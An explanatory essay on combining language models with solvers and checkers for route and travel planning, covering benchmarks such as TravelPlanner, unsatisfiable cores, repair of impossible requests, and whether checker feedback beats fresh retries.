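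In a test on the benchmark's descriptions, with reference labels from GPT-4.1, the method found 97% of the true matches, but 16% of the places it accepted were wrong. The similarity measure worked well for art museums but badly for "a park with hiking trails", where it ranked places worse than chance and removed 21% of the true matches. It saved only 17% of the calls to the language model.

On the 200 requests with such descriptions or with attributes such as wheelchair access, CRAFT answered 173 correctly with Flash Lite, 134 with GPT-4.1 and 118 with gpt-oss-20b. With gpt-oss-20b it produced 42 violations, more than on the whole main set of 1,000. For these requests, a language model decides whether a stop satisfies the request and the search uses its answer without checking it, so an optimal route can still end at a park without a playground.

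### Public transport: only the blanks to fill in

A much narrower task leaves less room for such mistakes. In *ChatPlanner* (Yang, Xue and Chen, 2026), a language model extracts the origin, destination and desired arrival time from a request for a journey in London, along with scores for four preferences. A program matches the place names with stops in the timetable. A search algorithm called MC-RAPTOR then works backwards from the arrival time to find journeys that offer good compromises between travel time, the number of changes and the traveller's main preferences.

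For comparison, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.0, from August 2025, access to Google Maps and other journey planners and asked it for complete routes. Both systems received the same 45 requests:

| | ChatPlanner | GPT-5.0 with map tools |
|---|---|---|
| Routes returned | 73 | 52 |
| Feasible | 99% | 35% |
| Wrong or unclear station | 1% | 25% |
| Wrong or missing part of the journey | 0% | 37% |
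| Wrong times | 0% | 17% |
| Wrong or missing walk | 0% | 17% |

ChatPlanner's one failure concerned a station name, the only part of the task in this table that depended on the language model. GPT-5.0 had access to good journey planners but lost some of their information when it wrote its own answers. It described a journey of at least 80 minutes as taking 23, and it recommended buses that don't serve the route. It gave at least one feasible route for 17 of the 45 requests. That count includes some routes with wrong times, which the researchers accepted as long as the traveller could still complete the journey.

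The 45 requests were easy to interpret because they all had the form "I need to get from X to Y by Z". For a harder test, 12 people wrote 120 requests in their own words. ChatPlanner's best language model, a small one with special training and similar examples to consult, got all three fields right in 98.3% of these requests. Without the training and examples, the same model got all three right in 47.5%. Errors at this stage are often hard to notice, because the search still finds a feasible journey, but to the wrong station or for the wrong time.

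The preferences are a less obvious weak point. Yang and colleagues use sentences such as "I don't want stairs or gaps" to teach the language model about travellers with limited mobility. ChatPlanner turns this sentence into a high score for accessibility, which the search weighs against travel time and the number of changes. The suggestions can therefore still include a fast journey with stairs, shown with a poor accessibility rating. That is a sensible compromise for a traveller who would prefer to avoid stairs, but the journey is infeasible for someone in a wheelchair, and the formal problem would need a constraint to exclude it.

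## What should happen when no route satisfies the request?

If ChatPlanner treated step-free access as a constraint, some travellers would get no journey. A planner should then tell them so and perhaps help them find something to change, but it can go wrong at both tasks. A solver that reports "unsatisfiable" has ruled out only the routes in the formal problem. And every change that makes the request solvable removes something from the formal problem that the user may have wanted.

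### What does "unsatisfiable" prove?

In the three-stop example, adding a rule that A comes first leaves only routes that reach C too late. The solver correctly reports that this formal problem has no solution, but three routes would meet the dispatcher's request to visit all three stops and reach C by minute 25.

As before, let F be the set of routes that satisfy the formal problem and W the set of routes that would work in the world. "Unsatisfiable" means that F is empty. This shows that W is empty too only if W is a subset of F, whereas trusting a route that the solver has found requires F to be a subset of W. An omitted constraint makes F larger, so it can allow a bad route but cannot cause a false report that no route exists. An added constraint makes F smaller and can exclude every good route. Wrong data can cause either error. For example, if the database lists the deadline at C as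 minute 15 instead of 25, no route can meet it.

A timeout proves nothing about either set. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2022), a set of slides on the SMT solver Z3, lists it as a separate outcome alongside "sat" and "unsat". A solver that runs out of time after trying the first three orders in the table of routes has found no route, although the next three orders are all feasible. If the solver was looking for the best route, it may have found a usable one before it stopped. CPMpy, a Python library for constraint solving, checks for this after Z3 returns "unknown" and reports any such solution as feasible but not proved optimal. A planner that reports every failure as "no route exists" would discard that route and mislead the dispatcher.

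### Which constraints conflict?

For the van with the added rule, the unsatisfiable core (the set of conflicting constraints that the solver returns) could be this:

- The van reaches A at minute 10 or later.
- The drive between A and C takes at least 20 minutes.
- A comes before C.
- The van reaches C by minute 25.

This core is minimal, because the other three can hold if any one of them is dropped.

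A core also makes false reports easier to catch. If the real request has a solution, that solution satisfies every correct constraint, so the correct constraints cannot conflict. Every core must then contain at least one wrong constraint. The dispatcher has to check only these four lines and would notice that the third is wrong. If all four are right, the request is impossible, even if the rest of the program contains mistakes.

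The dispatcher needs a short, accurate list for this. *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT* (Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, 2017) reports that Z3 returns a core without trying to minimise it, though Bjørner shows a setting that turns minimisation on. A core that hasn't been minimised might include the requirement to visit B. The language model could then suggest skipping B, which would not help, since the van would still reach C at minute 30.

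Benchmarks have started to test explanations as well as refusals. In *TREK* (2026), 267 of the travel tasks, a third of the total, are impossible by design. A correct answer has to give the right reason: the requested hotel, attraction or car type doesn't exist, no flight connects two of the cities, or the budget is too low.

### From a travel request to a Z3 program

The travel planner of Hao and colleagues uses unsatisfiable cores to suggest changes. Its language model follows worked examples to turn the request into steps and the steps into code. For a five-day trip to two cities, one step puts the first journey on day 0, the last on day 4 and the middle one in between, which becomes t₀ = 0, t₂ = 4 and t₀ < t₁ < t₂. The code also looks up flights, drives, restaurants, attractions and lodgings, and Z3 searches for values that satisfy all the constraints.

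When a request names a state and leaves the choice of cities to the planner, the example code sets up a separate Z3 problem for each ordered choice of cities. A state with 20 cities has 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. To prove that no trip exists, Z3 has to return "unsatisfiable" for every choice, and each core applies to only one choice.

In 2024 the planner, using Claude 3 Opus, solved 93.9% of the 1,000 requests in TravelPlanner's test set, while GPT-4 planning directly solved 4.4%. Both language models are long out of date, and later systems have also done well on it. *TriFlow* (2025), for example, reports pass rates above 95% for the budget and the other hard constraints.

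Every TravelPlanner request has a feasible plan, so the planner should never come back empty-handed. The published rates give these counts:

| Language model | Correct plan | Plan with a violation | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 939 | 15 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 902 | 13 | 85 |
| Mistral Large | 678 | 21 | 301 |

In most failures, the system returns no plan rather than a wrong one. This can result from a timeout, a crash or a false report that no plan satisfies the request. About 15 of the 1,180 requests in the validation and test sets (1.3%) timed out.

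The solver can falsely report that no plan exists if the language model encodes a constraint wrongly. When a traveller wanted "no shared room", Mistral Large required a room of the type "not shared room", which no lodging in the database has, instead of excluding shared rooms. In the runs that Hao and colleagues analysed, 15.0% of requests got no plan, and this mistake accounted for about half of them.

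The core might not expose such a mistake, because it consists of the short text labels attached to the constraints in the generated code. A label such as "room type satisfied" looks right even when the formula next to it is wrong, so the planner should also show what the formula requires.

Hao and colleagues also tried the method on 100 tasks of four other kinds, with GPT-4o writing the code. The method solved 89 optimally. Four of the failures were warehouse tasks in which a robot had to leave its base, visit several stations and return. The code had one variable for each station but also required the first and last variables to be the base, so a variable needed two values at once. For the van, the first stop would have to be both C and the depot. Three more warehouse programs used the wrong station numbers and so calculated wrong distances. Two programs for picking blocks left out the rule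 against choosing the same block twice, and two for sharing tasks among robots crashed.

Z3 was the solver in every test, and better translation improved the results. When GPT-4 first put the travel request into a fixed form, its success on the test set rose from 90.2% to 97.0%. Paraphrasing the instructions and examples lowered its success on the 180 validation requests from 93.3% to 86.7%.

A plan that passes can still be impossible in practice. In the paper's sample itinerary, three people have breakfast and lunch in St. Cloud, Minnesota, on the last day, then take a taxi home to Atlanta, a drive of 17 hours and 19 minutes. If they leave at noon, they get home after five the next morning, after the trip should have ended. The example code sets a taxi's arrival time equal to the length of the drive, as if every taxi left at midnight, and it allows lunch to be scheduled in a city the passengers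 have already left.

### How the planner repairs an impossible request

When Z3 returns a core, the language model reads the labels, looks up more information and suggests a change. In one example, the label is "invalid flight for transportation 0". The language model finds no flight from St. Petersburg to Rockford, searches for cities that do have a flight from St. Petersburg and suggests going to one of those instead. The user can accept, refuse, explain what matters to them or propose another change. The language model then edits the code, and Z3 runs again.

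Hao and colleagues tested this on two small sets of impossible requests. UnsatChristmas has 39 requests for international trips in Christmas week 2023, and the other set has 12 TravelPlanner requests that the researchers made impossible. One simulated user agreed to every suggestion, while each of the others refused to change one particular thing. The table shows how many requests became solvable within 20 rounds.

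| Simulated user | UnsatChristmas (39) | Modified TravelPlanner (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to everything | 92.3% | 100% |
| Keeps the budget | 61.5% | 83.3% |
| Keeps the destinations | 92.3% | 100% |
| Keeps non-stop flights | 87.2% | – |
| Keeps the airlines | 66.7% | – |
| Keeps the kinds of attraction | 89.7% | – |
| Keeps the means of transport | – | 91.7% |
| Keeps the type of lodging | – | 83.3% |
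| **Average** | **81.6%** | **91.7%** |

With at most ten rounds, the language model succeeded in an average of 78.6% of cases on UnsatChristmas and 85.0% on the other, smaller set. Without Z3 to test the changes, it succeeded in only about 25% of cases on both sets. With Z3 but not the core, it reached 63.7% on UnsatChristmas and 80% on the smaller set. The core therefore helped, but testing each change helped far more. The core's five-point advantage on the smaller set amounts to only three of 60 runs.

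The low figure for users with a fixed budget isn't necessarily a fault, because some of those trips may be impossible at that price and giving up would then be correct. Hao and colleagues don't report how many requests had an acceptable repair.

In UnsatChristmas, 27 of the 39 impossible requests have more than one problem, and a core may show only one of them. Suppose the van must reach C by minute 19 and return to the depot by minute 45. The solver may first report only that C is 20 minutes away. After the dispatcher has persuaded the customer to accept minute 20, the solver reports that the round takes at least 50 minutes. Vieira da Silva and colleagues saw this in their factory planner, where one conflict appeared only after the user had approved a repair for another. It is fairer to look for further conflicts before asking for the first concession, since the dispatcher might have preferred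 to cancel a stop.

### Who agrees to the change?

The success rate counts a request as repaired once a feasible plan exists, however much the traveller gave up to get it. The simulated user who agrees to everything therefore ties for the best score on both sets with the one who insists on the destinations. The simulated users are also easier to please than real travellers, who usually care about several things at once. For example, a simulated user with a fixed budget who wanted Christmas in London will accept Bangkok instead.

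Small changes can also defeat the purpose of a request. Vieira da Silva and colleagues' system received a request for a product with a depth of 2 mm, outside the drilling module's range of 5 to 10 mm, and suggested 5 mm instead. The module can drill to 5 mm, but whoever ordered the part may have no use for it at that depth.

In the planner of Hao and colleagues, the language model's instructions limit which requirements it may offer to relax. For TravelPlanner requests, it may suggest raising the budget, changing the destination, or dropping the requirements on lodging type or transport. It may not change the starting city or the number of cities to visit. Rules about pets and young children aren't among the permitted changes either, which protects families from a hotel that would turn them away. But the model may suggest dropping "no self-driving", which a traveller may have requested because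 they have no driving licence.

If the user gives no feedback, the planner goes ahead with the suggested change. The paper also describes a fully autonomous mode, in which the language model supplies default changes. No person then decides whether a different city is acceptable. That may be harmless if the traveller reads the draft before booking, but a planner that books automatically should stop and report the conflict.

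A dispatcher's agreement to relax a requirement does little to justify the change if the dispatcher was wrongly told that no route exists. In the van example with the added rule, the language model might suggest moving the deadline at C to minute 30. The dispatcher agrees, and the van drives D-A-B-C-D. The customer at C gets the parcel five minutes late, although D-C-B-A-D takes the same 50 minutes and would have been on time. The dispatcher should have seen the rule about A before being asked to change the deadline.

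The user may also lack the authority to relax a constraint. A dispatcher can accept a longer round, but the customer at C should have a say about a later delivery, and nobody can consent to driving an overweight van across a weak bridge. Designers could record whether each constraint can change and who has to approve the change. After an approved change, a program should compare the old and new constraints, because the language model edits the code and might remove more than the user agreed to. Z3 would not report an error, since a problem with fewer constraints is easier to satisfy.

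### Offering a choice of repairs

A planner can list several repairs and let the user choose. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" with the minimal conflicts and "How can I make the task solvable?" with sets of goals to give up. Each of these sets is a minimal correction set, meaning that removing all of it lets the remaining constraints hold together, but removing only part of it does not. If driving times are fixed, the van example has two such sets, one containing only the rule that A comes before C and the other only the deadline at C. A dispatcher who never asked for the rule would know to drop it.

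The solver can also work out how large a change has to be. Hao and colleagues let the language model suggest a figure, such as a budget of $5,000, and Z3 only tests whether it is enough. The traveller might agree to $5,000 when $4,200 would do. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a method for drones in which the language model chooses only whether to relax a condition or its timing, and an optimiser calculates the smallest sufficient change of that kind. For the van, this method would move the deadline to minute 30 and no further. The user may still give up more than necessary if the language model chooses the wrong kind of change.

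The smallest change may also lead to an expensive route. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, therefore search for trade-offs between route cost and constraint violation. Their system, MOID, works in three stages:

1. A language model writes one program that checks the constraints and another that scores how badly a route breaks them.
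2. A search algorithm keeps ten candidate solutions and repeatedly removes and reinserts customers or rearranges stops. It favours solutions that no other candidate beats on one measure without being worse on the other.
3. The language model writes a function that turns each remaining solution into a suggested change, such as a larger vehicle capacity or a later deadline.

Suppose B wants its delivery by minute 15 and C by minute 20. The van can meet either deadline but not both. If the score is the total number of minutes late, three of the six orders remain:

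| Route | Total minutes | Minutes late | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-B-C-A-D | 55 | 5 | C by minute 25 |
| D-C-B-A-D | 50 | 15 | B by minute 30 |
| D-A-B-C-D | 50 | 15 | B by minute 20 and C by minute 30 |

A method that minimises only the violation would return the first route. MOID could also show the dispatcher that five minutes of driving can be saved if customers accept longer delays. The last two routes have the same scores but affect the customers differently, so a program that keeps only one route for each pair of scores would hide one of these options from the dispatcher. The scores are harder to interpret when a problem has several kinds of limit, because the language model's scoring program then determines how many minutes of lateness count as much as one extra parcel.

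Li and colleagues tested MOID on 50 types of impossible vehicle routing problem with 25 nodes each. They scored results by hypervolume, which is higher when a set of solutions is good and covers a wide range of trade-offs, up to a maximum of 1.21 here. On the basic problem with a capacity limit, MOID scored 1.09. ARS, which looks for the least violation, scored 0.83, and OptiChat, which looks for the smallest change to the limits, scored 0.11. MOID also scored highest on the three other problems in the table of scores. Its lead is to be expected, because the other two systems don't look for a range of trade-offs.

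For the third stage, the researchers compared, on 100 solutions, two ways of calculating the suggested change. The simpler one moves each broken limit just far enough to allow the route. The other uses inverse optimisation to look for the smallest overall change to the limits. The language models wrote correct functions more often for the simpler method.

The test problems are less realistic than the van example. The printed examples limit the load on each route to "0 units", which a dispatcher would notice without help. For problems with time windows, the researchers divided the opening and closing times by ten, which made some customers impossible to reach in time. No dispatchers took part, so the tests don't show whether people choose better when they see several repairs.

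MOID also cannot prove that a request is impossible. Its search is heuristic, so when it finds no route without violations, one may still exist. All the systems in the main comparison received correct code, so the experiment did not test whether coding errors make a feasible request look impossible. If the language model had added the rule that A comes first, MOID could have offered the dispatcher a choice of later deadlines for C even though the original deadline could be met.

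## Do the checker's error messages help the language model fix its route?

When a request was impossible, testing each suggested change helped the language model in the planner of Hao and colleagues more than knowing which constraints conflicted. When a request does have a solution, the checker can send back a rejected proposal with the reasons for rejecting it, and the language model can try to repair the route. If the next proposal passes, the reasons may have helped, or the language model may just have needed another attempt. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) asks whether the prompts in any such loop add knowledge about the problem or merely tell the language model to try again.

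The three-stop example shows how much an error message could help. Suppose the checker has rejected D-A-B-C-D, and the language model picks its next order at random from the orders it hasn't ruled out.

| What the language model knows | Orders left | Feasible orders | Chance that the next one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh start) | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| D-A-B-C-D failed | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Every order that begins with A fails | 4 | 3 | 75% |

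Most checkers give a less useful message than the one in the last row, such as "the van reaches C at minute 30, five minutes late". The van is late because it visits A first, but a language model might respond to this message by swapping B and C, which leaves the van just as late, as the same swap did in the local search.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo in 2024 without testing it at any scale. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, then applied it to TravelPlanner. Their checkers, which they call critics, work as follows:

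1. A program sends the language model the request, the data on flights, hotels and restaurants, and an example of a finished plan.
2. A format critic tests whether a program can read the answer.
3. The other critics each test one constraint, such as the budget or the room type.
4. If every critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into one message, and the language model tries again. The loop ends after ten rounds.

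A typical message states that a hotel breaks the minimum-nights rule and that the breakfast on day 3 is not in the data.

As in any loop of this kind, soundness comes from requiring every critic to accept a plan, and completeness depends on which plans the language model proposes.

The guarantee also requires a complete set of critics. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 9 of 180 requests with all the critics, 5 with only the commonsense critics, 3 with only the hard-constraint critics, and 2 with only the format critic. With fewer critics, the language model gets less information, and the loop stops too early, at the first plan that satisfies the critics it has.

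The system must also withhold the last plan if the critics still reject it when the rounds run out. In the test with GPT-4-Turbo, the "delivery rate" was 100% although only 20.6% of the plans were correct, so the scoring evidently included plans that the critics had rejected. That is fine for a benchmark, but a traveller who received one of those plans might reasonably assume that it had passed.

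The 20.6% was a large improvement on the 4.4% that GPT-4-Turbo achieved alone. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose score rose from 10% to 65%. Both results are now dated, and the SMT planner of Hao and colleagues passed 90% on TravelPlanner in the same year. The critics were also the benchmark's own grading code, so any plan they accepted was correct by definition, but someone planning a real holiday has no such code.

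Another test used 200 trips through ten European cities, with a fixed number of days in each city, appointments on certain dates and only direct flights. The model o1-preview solved 4% of them alone and 15.5% in the loop with the checker. Valmeekam and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the run had cost $535, or about $17 for each correct trip.

### Could more attempts explain the improvement?

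If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 10% and k = 10, this is 65.1%, almost exactly what o1-preview achieved with the critics' help. Ten is also the maximum number of rounds Valmeekam and colleagues allowed, and they used all ten on TravelPlanner. (If the ten rounds came after a first answer, there were eleven attempts, and the formula gives 69%.) Independent attempts that stop at the first success would average 6.5 rounds per request, which is close to the loop's measured cost of 6.3 times that of asking once.

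The other results fit less well. The table adds two puzzles from the same paper. In Blocksworld, the language model has to rearrange stacks of blocks, and in Sokoban, it has to push boxes around a small warehouse.

| Language model and task | Alone | Rounds | Formula | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, TravelPlanner | 4.4% | 10 | 36.5% | 20.6% |
| o1-preview, TravelPlanner | 10.0% | 10 | 65.1% | 65.0% |
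| o1-mini, TravelPlanner | 1.7% | 10 | 15.5% | 41.1% |
| o1-preview, ten-city trips | 4.0% | 4 | 15.1% | 15.5% |
| o1-preview, hard Blocksworld | 23.6% | 7 | 84.9% | 98.2% |
| o1-preview, Sokoban | 12.7% | 7 | 61.4% | 43.6% |

The formula assumes that all requests are equally difficult. If the language model instead has a 20% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest, it still solves 10% at the first attempt, but only 45% after ten attempts. In the extreme case, it always solves one request in ten and never solves the others, so it stays at 10% however often it tries. For a given average success rate, unequal difficulty can only lower the result, so the formula gives the most that independent attempts could achieve.

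The match at 65% is too rough to show whether anything besides independent attempts contributed. If TravelPlanner's requests differ in difficulty, independent attempts alone would have fallen short of 65%, and something else in the loop must have made up the difference. But the first success rate is uncertain, because 18 successes in 180 requests are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 15%, for which the formula gives 46% to 80%.

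The result for o1-mini is better evidence that the loop did more than repeat the question. Even if the model's true success rate without the critics was 4.8%, the top of the 95% confidence interval, independent attempts would have reached at most 39%. The further improvement may have come from the critics' reasons, from seeing the rejected plan, or from simple corrections of the format, since an unreadable plan counts as a failure even if the trip is good. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how the o1 models use criticism, because OpenAI hides their reasoning.

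### Same number of rounds, different messages

A more direct test is to keep the checker and the number of rounds the same and change only the message. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports such a test on Blocksworld. The language model solved 40 of 100 problems with a single answer. It solved 37 of 50 when it could try again after being told only that its plan was wrong, and 43 of 50 when it was given a list of all the errors. The researchers concluded that more detailed feedback made little difference. The six extra plans could be due to chance, but a test with only 50 problems in each group could easily miss a real benefit of ten percentage points.

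*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) came to a similar conclusion on planning and graph colouring, where neighbouring nodes must get different colours. The language model often did about equally well however detailed the checker's feedback was. The researchers also tried repeating the same question without any feedback until the checker accepted an answer.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, found that some detail helped when GPT-4o-mini had to find meeting times that suited everyone's calendar. The model did consistently worse when it was told only that a time didn't work than when it was given all the clashes. Giving it only the first clash helped about as much as the full list. Showing it its earlier failed answers also helped, with little further gain beyond ten answers, but adding the checker's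 comments on those answers made no significant difference.

These experiments ran at temperature 0, where a language model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Retrying with the same prompt would therefore be almost useless, and any change to the prompt could help simply by producing a different route. Some of the benefit of feedback may come from this effect.

Two other changes had much larger effects. When the researchers asked the model for several meeting times in each round, accuracy after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%, though this mostly gives the model more attempts. The other change was to have a program act on the criticism. On TravelPlanner, when the critics rejected a hotel, the program deleted it from the data in the next prompt, so the language model could not choose it again. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's hardly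 changed.

Deleting options is safe only if they can't be part of any feasible plan. A hotel with a seven-night minimum can be deleted for a five-day trip. But a hotel with a three-night minimum may have failed only because the language model gave that city two nights, and deleting it could remove the one hotel that fits the budget. In the three-stop example, a program could safely exclude every order that begins with A, but not every order in which C comes after B, because D-B-C-A-D is feasible.

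### Do more detailed hints help a robot?

Wu and Mitra (2024), in *Can LLMs plan paths with extra hints from solvers?*, tested richer messages on robot paths. The language model lists waypoints from a start area to a goal, and the straight lines between them must avoid all obstacles. After a failure, Z3 calculates up to three kinds of text hint:

- Collision hints state whether the path starts and ends in the right place and which segments hit an obstacle.
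- Free-space hints list points that are clear of obstacles.
- Prefix hints give the longest part of the path, counted from the start, that is still valid.

The fourth kind of hint is a picture of the problem with the last path drawn on it. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long out of date, on ten problems from the literature (with up to 20 rounds) and 100 random ones (with up to five). Averaging their results over the three language models gives this comparison:

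| Hints | Problems from the literature | Random problems |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 57% | 56% |
| Collisions, free space and prefix | 58% | 48% |
| All of these and the picture | 55% | 50% |

On average, the extra hints did nothing for the first group and may have done harm in the second. (The last figure for random problems is doubtful. The paper's results for Gemini with pictures agree with those for a specially trained GPT-4o in 14 of 15 numbers, which looks like a copying mistake.)

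The extra text hints had large effects in opposite directions on different problems, which can't be seen in the averages. With these hints, Claude's success on the Canyon problem rose from four runs in ten to nine, but on Spiral it fell from eight to two. On another problem, the hint suggested a point free of obstacles but gave no safe way to reach it, and Claude's route went straight there through the obstacles in between. With collision hints alone, Claude had sometimes taken the long way round.

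On the two hardest problems, only three of 180 runs succeeded, whatever hints the models received. Wu and Mitra report that the language models almost never solved a problem from a single prompt, but they didn't test the same number of rounds without hints. The improvement with collision hints therefore includes the benefit of up to 19 further attempts.

### Who checks the city routes?

Shim and Wei (2026), in *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, report "refinement success" rates of 50% to 78% when GPT-4-Turbo planned tours of cities. They counted a refinement as successful if it made the route shorter, so these rates don't measure how often refinement made an infeasible route feasible. On average, refinement reduced the travel cost by 5% to 9%.

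For three types of problem formulated in advance, such as a single round trip or a tour over several days, the system has explicit inequalities that an outside program can test each route against. For new types, the language model checks its own route against its own description of the problem, so there is no guarantee that the check is sound. The experiments label both kinds of checking "self-verification" without distinguishing them.

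In 800 runs, checking raised the share of valid routes from 85.6% to 95.4%. The first rate was already so high that a single retry without any explanation would give 97.9%, if attempts were independent and a program rejected every invalid route. With more than 15 to 20 cities, most of the language models Shim and Wei tried often left out cities or visited them twice. The self-check still detected these errors, but the models couldn't reliably correct them.

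Feedback may also contribute little to the shorter routes. The language model proposes several tours, compares their lengths and keeps the shortest valid one, which is usually shorter than the first even without feedback. For ten cities, a program could find the shortest route by comparing all 181,440 possible round trips.

### A 2026 test with fresh retries

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) includes the comparison that most of the earlier work lacks. In its railway puzzles, several cars must reach an engine in the right order. The language model sees the board and adds all the missing track at once. A simulator then runs the cars, and if they crash, derail or arrive in the wrong order, the language model can submit a new layout, up to five in total.

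OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra solved 22.8% of 180 puzzles with its first answer. With three images of each failed run as feedback, it had solved 39.6% by its fifth. The researchers repeated the test with other kinds of feedback, always starting from the same first answers. They ran everything three times, which gave 540 first answers, of which 417 failed. For three of the kinds of feedback, they also examined what the model changed in its next answer.

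| After each failure, GPT-6.1 Terra gets | Solved within five answers | Next answer removes the fault | Next answer solves the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh start, with no history | 36.5% | 70 of 417 | 33 of 417 |
| Only the news that it failed | 36.1% | 111 of 417 | 39 of 417 |
| The type of error and its location | 35.4% | – | – |
| Three images of the failed run | 39.6% | 175 of 417 | 56 of 417 |

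Most of the rise from 22.8% to 39.6% therefore came from trying again. The images added about three percentage points to what fresh starts achieved, and the confidence interval for this difference just includes zero. Telling the model the type and location of the error, which is roughly what a route checker reports, helped no more than telling it only that it had failed.

The images helped GPT-6.1 Terra remove the original fault 2.5 times as often as with a fresh start, but 132 of the 175 layouts without that fault failed somewhere else. The cars share the same track, so a new piece that keeps one car from derailing may make it hit another. The parts of a delivery round or a holiday also affect each other. In TravelPlanner, for example, a different hotel can break the budget, one of the constraints that the critics in Gundawar and colleagues' system reported most often.

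Feedback also makes each attempt longer, because the language model has to read the history. When Li and colleagues gave each method 20,000 tokens per puzzle, feedback was ahead. With 40,000 tokens, fresh starts solved 40.6% of puzzles and image feedback solved 39.1%. Good feedback may therefore help when tokens are limited, but with more tokens a designer can do just as well by discarding the failed answer and starting again.

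The fresh starts also show how far off the resampling formula can be. If the puzzles were equally difficult, five independent attempts at 22.8% each would solve 73% of them, but the fresh starts solved 36.5%. After a failed first answer, a fresh second one succeeded only 8% of the time. These puzzles deliberately range from easy to hard, so the formula probably overestimates more here than on TravelPlanner. But TravelPlanner's requests also vary in trip length and number of constraints, which makes it more likely that the critics' messages contributed to o1-preview's 65%.

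GPT-6.1 Terra may not be typical of the best language models. On a separate set of 200 hard puzzles, it solved 0.5% on the first answer and 5.5% by the fifth, whereas the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol went from 30.5% to 59.5%. Sol may make better use of the images or benefit more from extra attempts. The researchers compared feedback with fresh starts only for Terra, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

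### Knowing the constraints and meeting them

An error message can help only if the language model interprets it correctly, and even simple messages can be ambiguous. In a film-recommendation test used in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), the comment that the suggestions "are not all TV shows" means the user wants TV shows. A system that interprets it as a request for fewer TV shows adds a constraint that excludes every good answer.

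TRACE treats each interpretation of the feedback as a guess. It makes several proposals that satisfy the supposed constraint and adopts the constraint only if none of the replies contradicts it. With at most 60 proposals, TRACE found suitable films in 86% of cases, compared with at most 48% for methods that put the same feedback into a language model's prompt.

In October 2026, the researchers also reported a test of TRACE on 50 TravelPlanner requests with two language models of very different ability:

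| Language model | All the user's constraints identified | Final plan passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 90% |

Qwen3-4B, a small language model, ended up with the right list of constraints almost as often as DeepSeek, but usually couldn't write a plan that met all the requirements. Some of the checks cover general rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, but the prompt stated those too. Clearer error messages would therefore probably help Qwen3-4B little, while a solver could take the same list of constraints and search for a plan. Slightly more of DeepSeek's plans passed than had complete lists, so DeepSeek must sometimes have met a requirement that TRACE had not yet identified. The test didn't compare feedback with fresh retries, so we don't know how much of DeepSeek's 90% came from the feedback.

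## Which errors can the checker not see?

The checker can only report violations of the requirements it tests. A bad route can pass, and the language model gets no error message, if the check omits a requirement such as a deadline or relies on wrong data, such as a map that shows a swamp as dry ground.

### What if the map is wrong?

Xiao and Yamasaki tested LLM-Advisor with faulty terrain maps by relabelling random patches of each map with the wrong terrain and giving the altered maps to GPT-5.5. The baseline route, its stated cost and the checker's own map stayed correct. The table shows how often the robot got a better route on 50 maps of each kind.

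| Noise in the language model's map | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 5% | 48% | 32% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |

On the Hard maps, the number of improved routes fell from 21 to 13. The effect is plausible, but 50 maps are too few to be sure of its size. No route got worse at any noise level. The acceptance rule guarantees this as long as the checker's map is right.

A real robot will often have only one map, which the language model and the checker will both use. The experiment doesn't cover that case. In the earlier example, twenty straight steps through mud cost 5 each, or 100 in total, while a detour over easy ground costs about 28. Suppose the baseline route takes the detour, but the map wrongly gives the mud a cost of 1 per step. The straight route then costs 20 on the map, so the checker accepts it as an improvement, and the robot drives into the mud. The three-line proof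 still holds, but only for costs on the map.

Such errors don't cancel out, because the checker accepts only routes that appear to have a lower cost, and so favours routes whose cost the map understates. A* would be even more vulnerable, because it searches the whole map for low-cost ground and would use the mislabelled patch whenever that shortened the route.

A missing obstacle can be worse than a wrong cost. *RAIBO-Wagon* (2026) describes a legged robot that tows a wagon. On sharp turns, the wagon swung into the robot's side view, and the robot sometimes failed to map an obstacle. Each time this happened, the robot pulled the wagon straight into the obstacle. Overall, the robot succeeded in 85% of runs.

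Fresh data, such as the opening hours Google looks up, help prevent some errors, but others can be found only during the trip. The robot in *TravExplorer* (2026) compares its expected and measured movement. If it hasn't advanced as expected, it marks the space in front of it as occupied. This works well for an unmapped wall, but at a cliff the robot could fall before it detects the error.

### Routes that fit the map but not the robot

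LLM-Advisor's checker ignores the robot's size and treats every terrain label as certain. An engineer can partly correct for size by enlarging every obstacle on the map by half the robot's width before the check. For a robot 60 centimetres wide, this closes any gap narrower than 60 centimetres. But a simplified outline of the robot can also exclude passages it could use, as *EXACT-MPPI* (2026) found in tests with narrow gaps, so the checker may reject routes that the robot could follow.

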